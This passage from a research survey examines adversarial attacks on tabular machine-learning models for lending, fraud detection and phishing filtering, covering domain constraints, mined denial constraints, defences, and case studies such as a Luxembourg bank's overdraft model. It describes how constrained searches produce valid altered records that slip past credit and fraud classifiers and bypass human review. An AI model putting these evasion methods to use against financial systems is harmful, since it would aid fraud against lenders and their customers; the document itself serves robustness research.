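Counting individual successes shows why the mask had opposite effects on the two datasets. A valid flip is an altered record that obeys every rule and changes the model's prediction. The filtered success rate is the number of valid flips divided by the number of all flips, while the feasible success rate divides it by the number of attacked records.

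| Dataset | Protocol | Valid flips | Filtered success rate | All flips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Filtering only | 3.7 | 0.1% before filtering | – |
| Lending Club | Constrained search | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | About 2,829 |
| Lending Club | With mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 2,832 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtering only | 0 | 0% before filtering | – |
| IEEE-CIS | Constrained search | 93.7 | 47.4% | About 198 |
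| IEEE-CIS | With mask | 4.3 | 100% | 4 |
| Sparkov | Filtering only | 0 | 0% before filtering | – |
| Sparkov | Constrained search | 17.0 | 100% | 17 |
| Sparkov | With mask | 13.0 | 100% | 13 |

Dividing the valid flips by the filtered success rate gives the total in the last column. On Lending Club, the mask left that total almost unchanged, at about 2,830, while the valid share rose from 73.2% to 100%, so the mask mostly stopped the attack from breaking rules. The repair step for loans corrects the instalment but not relationships between fields, such as open ≤ total. The mask freezes credit-bureau fields, which probably include the account counts, so the attack could no longer make those counts contradict each other. The attack lost no power because the network relies heavily on fields that borrowers report themselves.

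On IEEE-CIS the total fell from about 198 to 4 because the mask removed the fields that the attack needed. The valid share also rose to 100%. An attack can therefore have a filtered success rate of 100% whether it is very damaging or harmless, so the rate means little without the count.

The increase from 3.7 to 2,832.3 on Lending Club also shows that filtering can greatly undercount valid flips. Both attacks used the same budget and network. Filtering found almost no valid flips because the unconstrained attack almost never satisfied the instalment formula, not because such records were rare. Some of the 2,832.3 may slightly exceed the budget because the instalment was recalculated, but that can't account for a difference this large.

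Enforcing rules at every step of an attack doesn't always work well. When Sheatsley and colleagues tried it in early experiments, their learned rules sometimes confined the attack to small, isolated regions of valid records around the starting point, so they repaired records only at the end.

### Rankings that change with the protocol

*FraudBench* compared model families using Square Attack, which needs only a model's outputs and so works on decision trees. The models were the neural network, XGBoost (a tree ensemble) and a combination of both with logistic regression. Each cell gives the score without constraints, then the score after filtering.

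| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, then 0.432 | 0.037, then 0.548 | 0.063, then 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121, then 0.305 | 0.179, then 0.360 | 0.139, then 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, then 0.625 | 0.109, then 0.678 | 0.074, then 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first and XGBoost last without constraints, and filtering reverses the order. On Lending Club, the combination overtakes XGBoost after filtering. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first, but the neural network and the combination swap places.

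A bank that chose its model by the filtered scores would probably choose the one that ranks ordinary records best. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered records in all three datasets. Filtered scores can hide how many answers an attack changes. On Lending Club, Square Attack changed about 290 of XGBoost's answers and about 2,836 of the combination's, but the combination still has the better filtered score.

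The unconstrained ranking isn't reliable either, because it counts impossible records. A bank needs a comparison that runs Square Attack within the constraints, which the benchmark does not include. Its constrained searches use only one gradient attack and mainly one type of network, with three runs of each.

### Do constraints themselves protect a model?

An extra constraint would not help a perfect attacker against a fixed model. In this sense, Sheatsley and colleagues were right that constraints can help the defender. How much they help remains in dispute, because a real attack may fail due to the attacker's lack of skill rather than the constraints.

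Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the claim on the same phishing dataset with the same type of learned rules. They reported a feasible success rate of 87.6% for their own system, CaFA, compared with 60.0% for the best result from the 2021 study.

| Attack on phishing data | Valid successes before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | – | 60.0% |
| One-field-at-a-time attack, as reported in 2021 | – | 60.0% |
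| The 2021 version of PGD, rebuilt | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| PGD with better settings | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Changing PGD's settings raised its success rate from 32.4% to 67.1% under the same rules. CaFA did even better, partly because it scales its steps to each field and repairs as few fields as possible. It also reached 87.8% on bank-marketing data and 83.2% on Adult under this type of rule.

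The comparison with 60.0% isn't exact. Ben-Tov and colleagues trained their own network and learned their own rules, and their solver could change up to half the fields instead of a fifth. The 2021 code wasn't public, so the rebuilt version may differ from the original, which would explain why it scored so much lower. Even so, these rules give a network little protection if attacks still succeed on 87.6% of records.

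For this comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues chose the loosest set of rules their method could learn, to test against the least restricted attacker. Stricter rules lowered CaFA's feasible success rate on the bank data, from about 78% with a loose set of denial constraints to about 30% with a set that caught far more invalid records, although the stricter set also rejected more genuine ones.

The choice of attack still mattered under the stricter rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks and judged them by the same denial constraints.

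| Dataset | PGD, then solver | C-PGD | MoEvA2 | CaFA without field reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 14.1% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| Adult | 8.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 32.5% |

On the phishing network, the rules stopped nearly 98% of PGD's attacks, but CaFA succeeded on two records in three. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated the protection the rules gave. CaFA's gradient stage changed the network's answer on 99.8% of the records, but only 78.5% still fooled it after repair. Even so, repair was well worth doing, because it raised the share of records that obeyed the rules from 19.4% to 88.5%.

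Constraints therefore protect models to the extent that they exclude adversarial examples. Testing with a weak attack overstates this protection. The feasible success rate of the best attack so far is a lower limit on the model's weakness, since a better attack could raise it.

### Defences

Rejecting invalid records before they reach the model works against attackers who don't know the rules. In the Lending Club experiment, this check would stop all except 3.7 of the unconstrained attack's flips, but none of the 2,832.3 flips from the constrained search with the mask.

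*FraudBench* also tested a cruder check that clips any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The scores below are for the constrained search with the mask, except those for CCFD, which has no rules.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
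| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping never helped. An attack that changes each field by at most 0.1 rarely uses extreme values, so there is little to clip. But fraudulent payments can have extreme values even without an attack, and clipping them may remove a useful signal, which would explain the lower scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

Adversarial training improved the score on all three datasets with rules, most on Lending Club. The scores of 0.316 on Lending Club and 0.453 on IEEE-CIS are higher than the undefended network's scores on unaltered records. The training may have improved the network's ranking in general. It may also have made the gradients less useful to CAPGD without making the network safer. Running an attack that doesn't use gradients could show whether this second explanation is right.

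Simonetto and colleagues tested their stronger search, MoEvA2, against adversarial training and against a defence that adds constraints. This defence takes two important fields and creates a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 75,000. An application for 14,900 from someone who earns 60,000 has a 0 in the new field. If an attack raises the amount to 15,100, it must also change the 0 to 1, or the record becomes invalid. The table shows MoEvA2's feasible success rate.

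| Model | No defence | Adversarial training | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | – |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

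The added constraints may hinder the search more than they hinder a real attacker. An applicant never fills in the extra field, because the lender's software calculates it from the other two. An attack that did the same calculation after each step would satisfy the new rule, much as *FraudBench* handles the instalment. On the loan network, the defences mostly slowed MoEvA2, which took about 100 generations instead of 12 to reach 84% success. The near-zero results on the botnet network may also understate what a real attacker could do, because a longer search defeated a later botnet model that had seemed robust.

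### Training on invalid examples

Producing valid examples for every round of training takes time, especially with a solver. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that the time required could make adversarial training with CaFA impractical, and suggest relaxing the repair step. Using invalid examples would save time if they worked just as well.

Training on adversarial examples generated without constraints could in principle protect a network against valid attacks, because a network that resists every change within the budget also resists the valid ones. But training covers only the examples that an attack finds. If those all violate the domain constraints, the network may learn nothing about the valid records that fool it. It may also lose accuracy on real records by learning to handle records that never occur.

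The Lending Club result offers some indirect evidence that training on invalid examples can help against valid attacks. *FraudBench* trained its network on examples from CAPGD. Without the repair step, only about 0.1% of that attack's loan records were valid. The training probably used this version, in which case nearly all the examples that raised the score against valid attacks from 0.105 to 0.316 were invalid. The small budget could explain why, because a record with a slightly higher income and an instalment that is a few dollars off is very close to a valid record and has nearly the same effect on training.

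Training on valid examples doesn't guarantee a good defence either. Simonetto and colleagues retrained copies of the loan network on valid examples only, with each set generated from the same original loans. Training on examples from C-PGD reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 94.90%, while training on examples from MoEvA2 reduced it to 85.20%. Both sets obeyed every rule, so the difference came from the attack that produced them. Neither study compared training on valid examples with training on invalid ones from an equally strong attack, so their results don't separate the effect of validity from the effect of strength. Whatever the training examples, the test afterwards should use a strong attack that stays within the rules.

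## How well written and mined rules match the real domain

A proof or a feasible success rate is only as reliable as the rules it is based on. Testers can get rules from documents, code, or experts, mine them from data, or train a generative model to imitate real records.

| Source | Best case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data dictionaries and preprocessing code | Exact types, category lists and formulas | No information on links that the software doesn't compute |
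| Experts | Rules that also hold for records nobody has seen yet | Few rules, some of which describe habits |
| Mining | Thousands of rules for little expert time | Coincidences become rules, and subtle links go missing |
| Generative models | A sense of which combinations are common | No guarantee that any rule holds |

### Rules that people write

Preprocessing code is the best source of structural rules because it creates the encoding. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that types, permitted values and one-hot rules usually follow directly from this code. The code that calculates an instalment also contains the exact formula and the rounding. But code doesn't show how fields supplied from outside, such as age and marital status, are related.

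A data dictionary may describe those links, but only as its writers understood them. Codes for missing values are a common source of error. In the bank-marketing data as Ben-Tov and colleagues encode them, −1 means the outcome of the previous campaign is unknown. An analyst who assumed that category codes start at 0 would exclude every client the bank had never contacted before.

Language models can now also infer relationships between columns from data dictionaries. *Generating Logically Consistent Synthetic Supply Chain Data with LLM-Driven Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) gives several models the column names and descriptions and asks how the columns are related; one version takes a majority vote among three models. It checks the answers against relationships annotated by hand. Voting can correct one model's mistake, but it can't recover a local convention that the descriptions omit,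 because all the models read the same text.

Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Denial Constraints* that expert rules take a lot of work to write, because the writer has to know both the subject and the constraint language. Each of their eight datasets has 7 to 25 columns but only 3 to 13 expert rules.

Experts can also write rules that are too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues use four expert rules for the bank data.

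| Rule | Records that obey it |
|---|---|
| If there was no previous contact, the previous outcome is unknown | 100.0% |
| There was no previous contact exactly when the previous outcome is unknown | 100.0% |
| Students are single and at most 35 | 99.8% |
| Administrative workers have secondary education | 100.0% |

The first rule follows from what the fields mean, since a campaign that never reached a client can't have had an outcome. The last two only describe the bank's usual clients. A married student of 40 could open an account, and an administrative worker could have a degree.

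### Mining denial constraints

A denial constraint names conditions that must never hold together. The first bank rule becomes

¬(previous = 0 ∧ outcome ≠ unknown)

where "previous" counts earlier contacts. Any "if … then" rule can take this form by joining the "if" part to the opposite of the "then" part. Denial constraints can also compare two records, t and s. For example, ¬(t.ID = s.ID) means that no two records share an ID.

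Zhou, Han and Wan (2026), in *EviDC*, describe the usual way to mine these rules.

1. List the possible comparisons between two records. Categories can be equal or different, and numbers can also be larger or smaller.
2. For every pair of records, note all the comparisons that hold. Database researchers call this the pair's evidence.
3. Search for the shortest combinations of comparisons that never appear together in any pair's evidence. Each one is a denial constraint that the data obey.

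The second step usually takes the longest, because 10,000 records form almost 100 million ordered pairs. Livshits and colleagues needed more than 20 hours to build the evidence for 582,000 flight records. Using a 40% sample cut the whole run from almost 21 hours to 70 minutes.

Most rules mined this way compare two records, but a verifier or an attack has to judge one invented record. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore fix the second record to one from the training data. Suppose the miner finds this rule:

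¬(t.previous = s.previous ∧ t.outcome ≠ s.outcome)

The rule means that clients with the same number of earlier contacts had the same outcome. This is false in general, because a single call can succeed with one client and fail with another. But if s is a client the bank never contacted, the rule becomes the first bank rule. For each mined rule, the system keeps the training records that produce the fewest conflicts with genuine data.

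### Tolerating exceptions

Many miners tolerate a small share of violations, so they can find rules that are false in general. For example, a bank might have 100 clients. It never contacted 80 of them, and it contacted ten once, with five successes and five failures. It contacted the other ten more than once, each a different number of times. The rule that clients contacted equally often have the same outcome fails only for pairs that combine a success and a failure among the ten clients contacted once. These are 50 of the 9,900 ordered pairs, or 0.5%, so a miner with a limit of 1% accepts the rule.

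The limit could also apply to the share of records that must be deleted to remove every violation. Here that means five clients, or 5% of the data, so the same rule would fail a 1% limit. Livshits and colleagues give an example with 15 taxpayers, in which 0.95% of pairs break a rule but 13.3% of the taxpayers would have to be deleted. Ben-Tov and colleagues set their limit at 1%, but describe it in one place as a share of pairs and in another as a share of records.

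Rule miners need to tolerate some violations because real data contain errors. Livshits and colleagues took 10,000 records from each of their eight datasets and altered each value with a probability of 0.1%. With no tolerance, mining recovered almost none of the expert rules. It tended to find longer versions with extra conditions that made exceptions for the errors. For example, the rule that a share's highest price of the day can't be below its lowest gained conditions about the opening and closing prices. The longer rule rejects fewer invalid records, so the domain it encodes is too wide.

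Mining recovered an average of 71%, 72% and 97% of the expert rules under three ways of counting exceptions, using the best tolerance for each. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the tolerances that recovered the most expert rules. The figures also don't measure how many false rules the miner returned.

### Links that mining misses

To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues let the miner compare only the same field in two records, without arithmetic. In loan data, such a miner could find the rule that, at the same rate and term, a larger loan never has a smaller instalment. If the training data contain loans of 9,000 and 11,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, this rule limits the instalment on a loan of 10,000 to between 298.93 and 365.36. The correct instalment is 332.14, but 340 would also satisfy the rule.

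The rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts is harder to recover. The closest rule about pairs of applicants would be that no applicant has more open accounts but fewer total accounts than another. Many real pairs break this rule, such as an applicant with 8 open accounts out of 10 and another with 6 out of 14, so the miner would discard it.

Similarly, the rules mined from the phishing data captured that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlinks.

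### Valiant's algorithm

Valiant's algorithm, which Sheatsley and colleagues used, starts with every rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. In a small version of the bank example, let c be true if the bank has contacted the client before, and let u be true if the previous outcome is unknown. There are four possible rules with two conditions, and three made-up clients are enough to delete three of them.

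| Client | Rule that the client breaks |
|---|---|
| Never contacted, outcome unknown | c ∨ ¬u |
| Contacted, outcome known | ¬c ∨ u |
| Contacted, but nobody recorded the outcome | ¬c ∨ ¬u |

The remaining rule, c ∨ u, means that anyone the bank never contacted has an unknown outcome, which is the first bank rule again. However, the algorithm permanently deletes any rule that a record violates, so a single typing error that gives an uncontacted client a known outcome would delete this rule too.

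Real fields have many possible values, so Sheatsley and colleagues group continuous numbers into bins and use the most permissive version of the algorithm. Each rule lists one value for every field, and a record satisfies the rule if it matches at least one of those values. Changing one field of a valid record can therefore break a rule only if that field was its only match, and changing a number within its bin can't break any rule.

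Sheatsley and colleagues prove that the strictest version, by contrast, accepts only the records in its training data. Versions between the two extremes would be more useful, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found them too slow to run.

### Breaking known rules on purpose

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of both kinds of mined rules on 1,500 bank records that were not used in the mining. Completeness, the share of these genuine records that satisfy every rule, is easy to measure.

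Soundness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all invalid records, so the researchers created some. For each of the four expert rules, they took every test record that satisfied the mined rules and assigned a random value that violated the expert rule. For instance, a client with no previous contact might get the outcome "success". They then counted how many of these altered records the mined rules rejected.

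| Mined rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set combines 7,000 denial constraints with 500 training records each, which gives 3.5 million checks. The set that Ben-Tov and colleagues used for most of their attacks has one training record per constraint and had the best balance of the two scores. With similar settings, completeness was 95.4% on the phishing data and 84.7% on Adult.

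Although the miner allowed each rule a violation rate of at most 1%, the chosen rules together reject 11.7% of the genuine test records.

The soundness scores depend heavily on the four expert rules. Two of them concern the same link between contact and outcome, so that link accounts for half of the score. The rules about students and administrative workers can also lower the score of a good rule set. If the test changes a student's age to 40 and the mined rules accept the record, their soundness score falls, although such a client could exist. The scores are useful for comparing rule sets on the same test, but 75.1% isn't the share of all impossible records that the chosen set would reject.

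### Using mined rules in a verification query

If a verifier defines the domain by the 5,000 chosen rules and proves that a model is fair there, the proof doesn't cover the 175 or so of the 1,500 genuine test records that lie outside that domain. Those clients probably have unusual combinations of values, and a model may be more likely to make mistakes on them because it was trained on few similar records.

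If the verifier returns a counterexample instead, the record may still be impossible, since the rules accepted about a quarter of the deliberately broken records. The share of counterexamples that are spurious may differ from a quarter, because the test broke records at random, while a solver searches for inputs on which the model fails. If the model fails only on impossible records, every counterexample will be spurious.

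The other rule sets either reject many genuine records or accept many broken ones. A proof covering only inputs that satisfy the largest rule set would leave out 85.6% of genuine test records. Valiant's rules would leave out only 0.9%, but they accepted 92.1% of the broken records.

Extra inputs can't invalidate a proof of this kind, so the safest domain for one uses only rules that follow from definitions, arithmetic or the encoding. Mined rules are more useful afterwards, for sorting counterexamples. An analyst can look first at the counterexamples that satisfy every mined rule, then ask an expert about each rule that the others break. It also helps to check a fresh set of genuine records against the encoded domain before running any query, because each rejected record is either a data error or evidence that a rule is wrong.

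### Generative models

A generative model learns from real records and produces new ones that resemble them. It can learn that some combinations of values are unlikely without anyone writing a rule, but it can still produce impossible ones.

Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, tested five such models on five datasets with known rules. They used the violation rate from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, the share of generated records that break at least one rule. The rate exceeded 50% in 13 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. It ranged from 7.1% to 70.4% on Lending Club loans and was 100% for every model on house prices.

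Throwing away the invalid records is impractical at such rates, so Stoian and Giunchiglia added a layer that corrects the fields one at a time. If a model generates a record with 14 total accounts and 16 open ones, and the layer handles the total first, it lowers the open accounts to 14. It can also handle rules that contain "or". The layer removed every violation, and classifiers trained on the corrected records had a higher F1 score on real data than those trained on uncorrected records in 19 of 20 comparisons.

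The layer enforces only the rules that someone has written. One rule for the house data requires homes in two ZIP codes to cost more than $400,000. A cheaper home there would be unusual but possible.

### Counterfactual explanations with denial constraints

A counterfactual explanation is an altered record for which the model gives a different answer. Explanation tools often produce impossible records, as DiCE did when it suggested actions to rejected loan applicants. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) therefore combine DiCE with a solver. DiCE proposes several altered records, the solver changes each one to the nearest record that obeys the rules, and the program runs the model on the repaired records. If a repair brings back the original answer, DiCE starts again from the repaired record.

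Asael and colleagues prove that the repair step, known as projection, is intractable unless P = NP, so a method that is fast on every case is very unlikely to exist. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a version of the SAT problem in which each clause has three conditions joined by "or", as in (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z).

This clause fails only when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. It therefore has the same meaning as the denial constraint

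¬(x = 0 ∧ y = 0 ∧ z = 1)

If every clause becomes a denial constraint in this way, a valid record exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding valid records would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, even though each rule concerns only a single record.

In practice, analysts already have some valid records, but finding the valid record nearest to a given one is still hard. Suppose each yes/no field represents a junction in a road network, and for each road, a rule requires at least one of the junctions at its ends to be 1. The record with all ones is valid, but the valid record nearest to all zeros identifies the smallest set of junctions that touches every road, and finding that set is NP-hard.

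Many practical cases are still manageable. On a large census dataset, a run with the plain solver took 18,871 seconds. Asael and colleagues reduced this to 301 seconds by preparing the rules in advance, a one-time step that took another 6,168 seconds. A second method, which leaves out training records that can't conflict with the altered one, took 334 seconds without that preparation. For example, if the altered record is an apartment that can't become a house, and a rule compares only properties of the same type, the solver can skip every house.

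The experiments used ten records from each of four datasets, with ten runs. Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's suggestions broke at least one rule, while none of the new method's did. On two datasets, the new method's suggestions were less than 10% further from the original record than DiCE's. On the census data they were about 31% further, and on New York housing they were 36% to 45% closer.

Methods designed to produce plausible records did no better than DiCE on the Adult data. Asael and colleagues tested four of them, including two generative models, and every suggestion broke at least one rule. Faulty rules may explain some of these violations, since the rules mined by Ben-Tov and colleagues rejected 15.3% of genuine Adult records. But they are unlikely to explain most of them, because that rate is far below 100%.

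Asael and colleagues argue that an overly specific set of mined rules may exclude valid records but never admits invalid ones. This is true only if the set also contains every genuine rule. For the census data, they used a random 200 of the 2,566 mined rules. In the bank experiment, a quarter of the broken records still passed even with 5,000 rules.

### Rare records and impossible ones

One rule in the New York housing example shows how a mined domain can differ from the real one. Under this rule, a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have less floor area. The data contain a Brooklyn apartment with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet. The rule therefore excludes every apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and more than 704 square feet.

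DiCE suggested a one-bedroom apartment with 1,750 square feet, which broke the rule, although large one-bedroom lofts exist. One of the method's own suggestions, an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, is stranger but satisfies the rules.

Data alone can't show whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare. Livshits and colleagues give the example of ZIP code 84536, which covers parts of both Utah and Arizona. About 0.03% of US ZIP codes cross a state line. A miner that tolerates exceptions can't distinguish the records of residents in these areas from typing errors, so it may infer the rule that each ZIP code belongs to one state. The rule does little harm if a clerk reviews the addresses it flags, but if a verification query assumes it, the proof won't cover some real people.

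The reason behind a rule is a better guide to whether it holds in the real domain than the number of exceptions in the data. A client with no previous contact can't have a previous outcome, whatever the data contain. The limit of 35 on students' ages depends on how people live, so it would be a poor constraint to use in a proof even if every student in the data satisfied it.

### Rules that go out of date

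Rules can also become wrong when the domain changes. If the lender introduces a 48-month loan, the rule that terms are 36 or 60 months excludes valid applications. A proof that assumed this rule still holds for the old terms but doesn't cover the new loans, and an input check that enforces the rule will reject them all.

Mined rules have the same problem, and mining them again is slow. EviDC, a method by Zhou and colleagues, updates the rules as records arrive. It stores them in a tree, where rules with the same first conditions share a branch, and stops comparing two records as soon as it is clear that they can't break any rule. If a new record breaks a rule, EviDC removes that rule and looks for a narrower version that still holds for the data.

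In an example from Zhou and colleagues, no two employees share an ID until a new employee's record has an ID already in use. The update could replace the rule with a weaker one, that no two employees share both an ID and a name. They treat the new record as valid, but a duplicate ID is more likely to be a typing error. If so, the update has weakened a correct rule to fit a mistake. Someone who knows how the company issues IDs should decide whether to change the rule or correct the record.

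## Case studies on real records and surveys of practice

Rule sets can be incomplete, so researchers sometimes check an altered record by building the object it describes, such as a web page, or by asking people whether the record looks realistic. Both methods take more work than checking rules, and the tests described here are small.

### The argument for judging the real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, argue that an attack counts only if it produces a valid object. There is usually no way to turn an altered list of feature values back into an object, and several objects may share the same list.

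They name four kinds of constraint that an altered object has to satisfy. The table applies them to a loan application.

| Constraint | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change | Applicants can request a different amount but can't edit credit-bureau files |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does what the attacker needs | The loan still pays out |
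| Plausibility | The object looks real to a person who inspects it | The payslips match the stated income |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives software that runs before the model | A false instalment fails this test if the lender recalculates it |

Rules on the model's inputs can express only part of this. If the payslips aren't among those inputs, no such rule can require them to match the income. Plausibility is especially hard to automate, and Pierazzi and colleagues expect it to often need human inspection.

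Editing an object can change fields that the attacker didn't mean to change. These are called side-effect features. For example, adding a function call to a program may require new parameters and imports, which the model may also take as input. The same addition can have different side effects in different programs, so an attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

This problem is more predictable in payment data. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) describes fraud models that use both raw fields and totals and averages computed from many transactions. Reducing one payment from 400 to 300 also lowers the card's total for the day. A tester can change the raw payment and run the bank's own code to recompute the other fields, which comes close to testing a real transaction and takes little extra work.

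Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on the real object can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists within the rules. A proof that no such feature-space attack exists therefore also shows that no real attack can succeed, as long as the rules admit every record that a real altered object could produce. Conversely, a feature-space attack within the rules implies a real one if the attacker can produce every feature change that the rules allow. That condition holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for loan files or programs.

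Ben-Tov and colleagues reply that testers need a method that works in many domains. They know of no general technique for altering real objects, and researchers keep developing new techniques even for closely related domains. Feature-space rules take less manual work.

The two positions are compatible if testers use feature space to screen for possible attacks and then try to build the ones they find. The more of these attacks they can build, the more they can trust the screening alone.

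### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their attack system, CaFA, on 11 real phishing pages from a public archive, all of which their own neural network detected. CaFA proposed altered feature values for each page, and the researchers tried by hand to build a working page that matched them. They succeeded for up to six of the 11 pages, and the network failed to detect those six.

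Adding mined rules did not improve on a version of CaFA that simply changed fewer features. Mined rules protect only the relationships between features that the miner found, whereas leaving most of a real page's features unchanged also respects rules that nobody has written down.

Eleven pages are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, six successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%, at 95% confidence. The comparison between the two versions of CaFA is weaker still, because it couldn't have shown that the mined rules help even if they do. If the version without them succeeded on six pages, the rules could have added at most five successes. Adding all five without losing any would still fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

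The researchers themselves also judged which pages they could build, and someone more skilled might have built others. Their network used only ten features, while a deployed filter might also use lists of known phishing sites or rules written by experts. The six pages still show that this network can miss real phishing pages.

### An overdraft system at a bank

For *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The bank's system decides whether to allow an overdraft when a payment would take an account below zero. It had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. The model is a random forest of 500 trees with 80% accuracy on test data.

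Each request has 46 fields, of which an attacker could change 16. The bank controls some of the other 30, such as the customer's risk level, and computes others from past data. A confidentiality agreement keeps the real fields and rules secret, but Ghamizi and colleagues give invented examples of similar complexity. In these examples, the payment must exceed the balance, because otherwise there is no overdraft. The risk level is a whole number from 1 to 10. The debt rate equals monthly repayments divided by monthly income, so changing the income also changes the rate.

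They first ran three attacks that ignore these rules. One was designed for decision trees, and the other two, PGD and C&W, targeted a neural network trained to imitate the forest. They then added the rules to the tree attack and tried CoEvA2, an evolutionary search that preceded MoEvA2. These last two runs started from 4,000 requests that the bank's model had correctly refused.

| Attack | Changed the answer | Satisfied the rules | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
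|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C&W | 80.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree attack with rules | 25.85% | 0.20% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 27.1% | 58.9% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

The last column reflects what matters to the bank, because a wrongly approved overdraft of a few euros does little harm. CoEvA2 met all the conditions for about 340 of the 4,000 requests and produced more than 13,000 valid altered versions of them. The full run took about 24 days.

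Ghamizi and colleagues also tried a solver-based attack on FICO home-equity data, which have half as many fields and simpler rules. After 20 hours, it had found no adversarial example that satisfied them. The 0% results at the bank, as on the Lending Club data, reflect how weak the attacks were more than how safe the model is.

The bank sends only refused requests to an employee, who can overrule the system. It checks approved requests later, by seeing whether the customer repays on time. An attack that turns a refusal into an approval therefore also avoids human review. In their 2024 paper on CAA, Simonetto and colleagues cite the bank study as evidence that manual checks could stop attacks and that attackers therefore need inconspicuous changes. That reasoning would apply at this bank only if employees also reviewed some approvals. They might well notice CoEvA2's requests then, because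 in successful runs the search soon raised the overdraft to the largest amount the system allows.

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model after adding 4,000 successful altered requests to its training data, each labelled as one to refuse. They then ran CoEvA2 from 4,000 new starting requests and found no valid adversarial examples. A longer or different search might still succeed, as one did against the botnet network. They don't report whether the retrained model refused more genuine customers.

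The retrained model ran alongside the original during testing. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest treating a request as a likely attack if the original model approves it and the retrained one rejects it. Sending those requests to an employee would restore the human check that the attack avoids.

The study used real requests and a real bank's model, but nobody submitted an altered request to the live system. The bank verified many of the altered requests, which is better evidence than a rule check alone. The paper doesn't report how many the bank verified or by what standard, and it doesn't test whether an attacker could change all 16 fields in practice.

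### Patients and insurance customers

With medical data, it is harder to say what real object an altered record describes. In their 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues altered the records of intensive-care patients who had died, so that a model would predict survival. They counted an altered record as valid if it satisfied about 30 linear rules. But a record with different readings describes a different patient, and nobody knows whether that patient would have survived, so the new prediction might be right. A doctor could judge whether the readings can occur together, but not whether the patient would have lived.

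The attack makes more sense as a test of data errors or tampering. In either case, only the patient's file is wrong, so the correct answer stays the same. The altered record doesn't have to describe a possible patient, as long as the hospital's software would accept it.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) names insurance pricing as a possible use of a testing method but applies the method only to credit data. Small changes to the credit records lowered the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar calls the changes plausible because they keep each field within its range and leave locked fields alone, but the paper reports no comparison of the altered records with real applications and no review by lenders.

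### What people accept as realistic

Simonetto and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had proposed several measures of how noticeable a change to a record is, but had not tested them on people. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) reported a small class survey on a related question. The survey gave 17 university students a record from the Adult census data, describing a man for whom the model predicted a high income. The students changed his sex to female and could then alter up to seven fields to try to find a realistic woman for whom the model would predict a low income.

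Nine students found one. Classmates then made 12 judgements of these nine records. They accepted the record as valid every time, meaning that it respected real-world constraints. In six of the 12 judgements, they found it too different from the original, for example because the student had changed the level of education.

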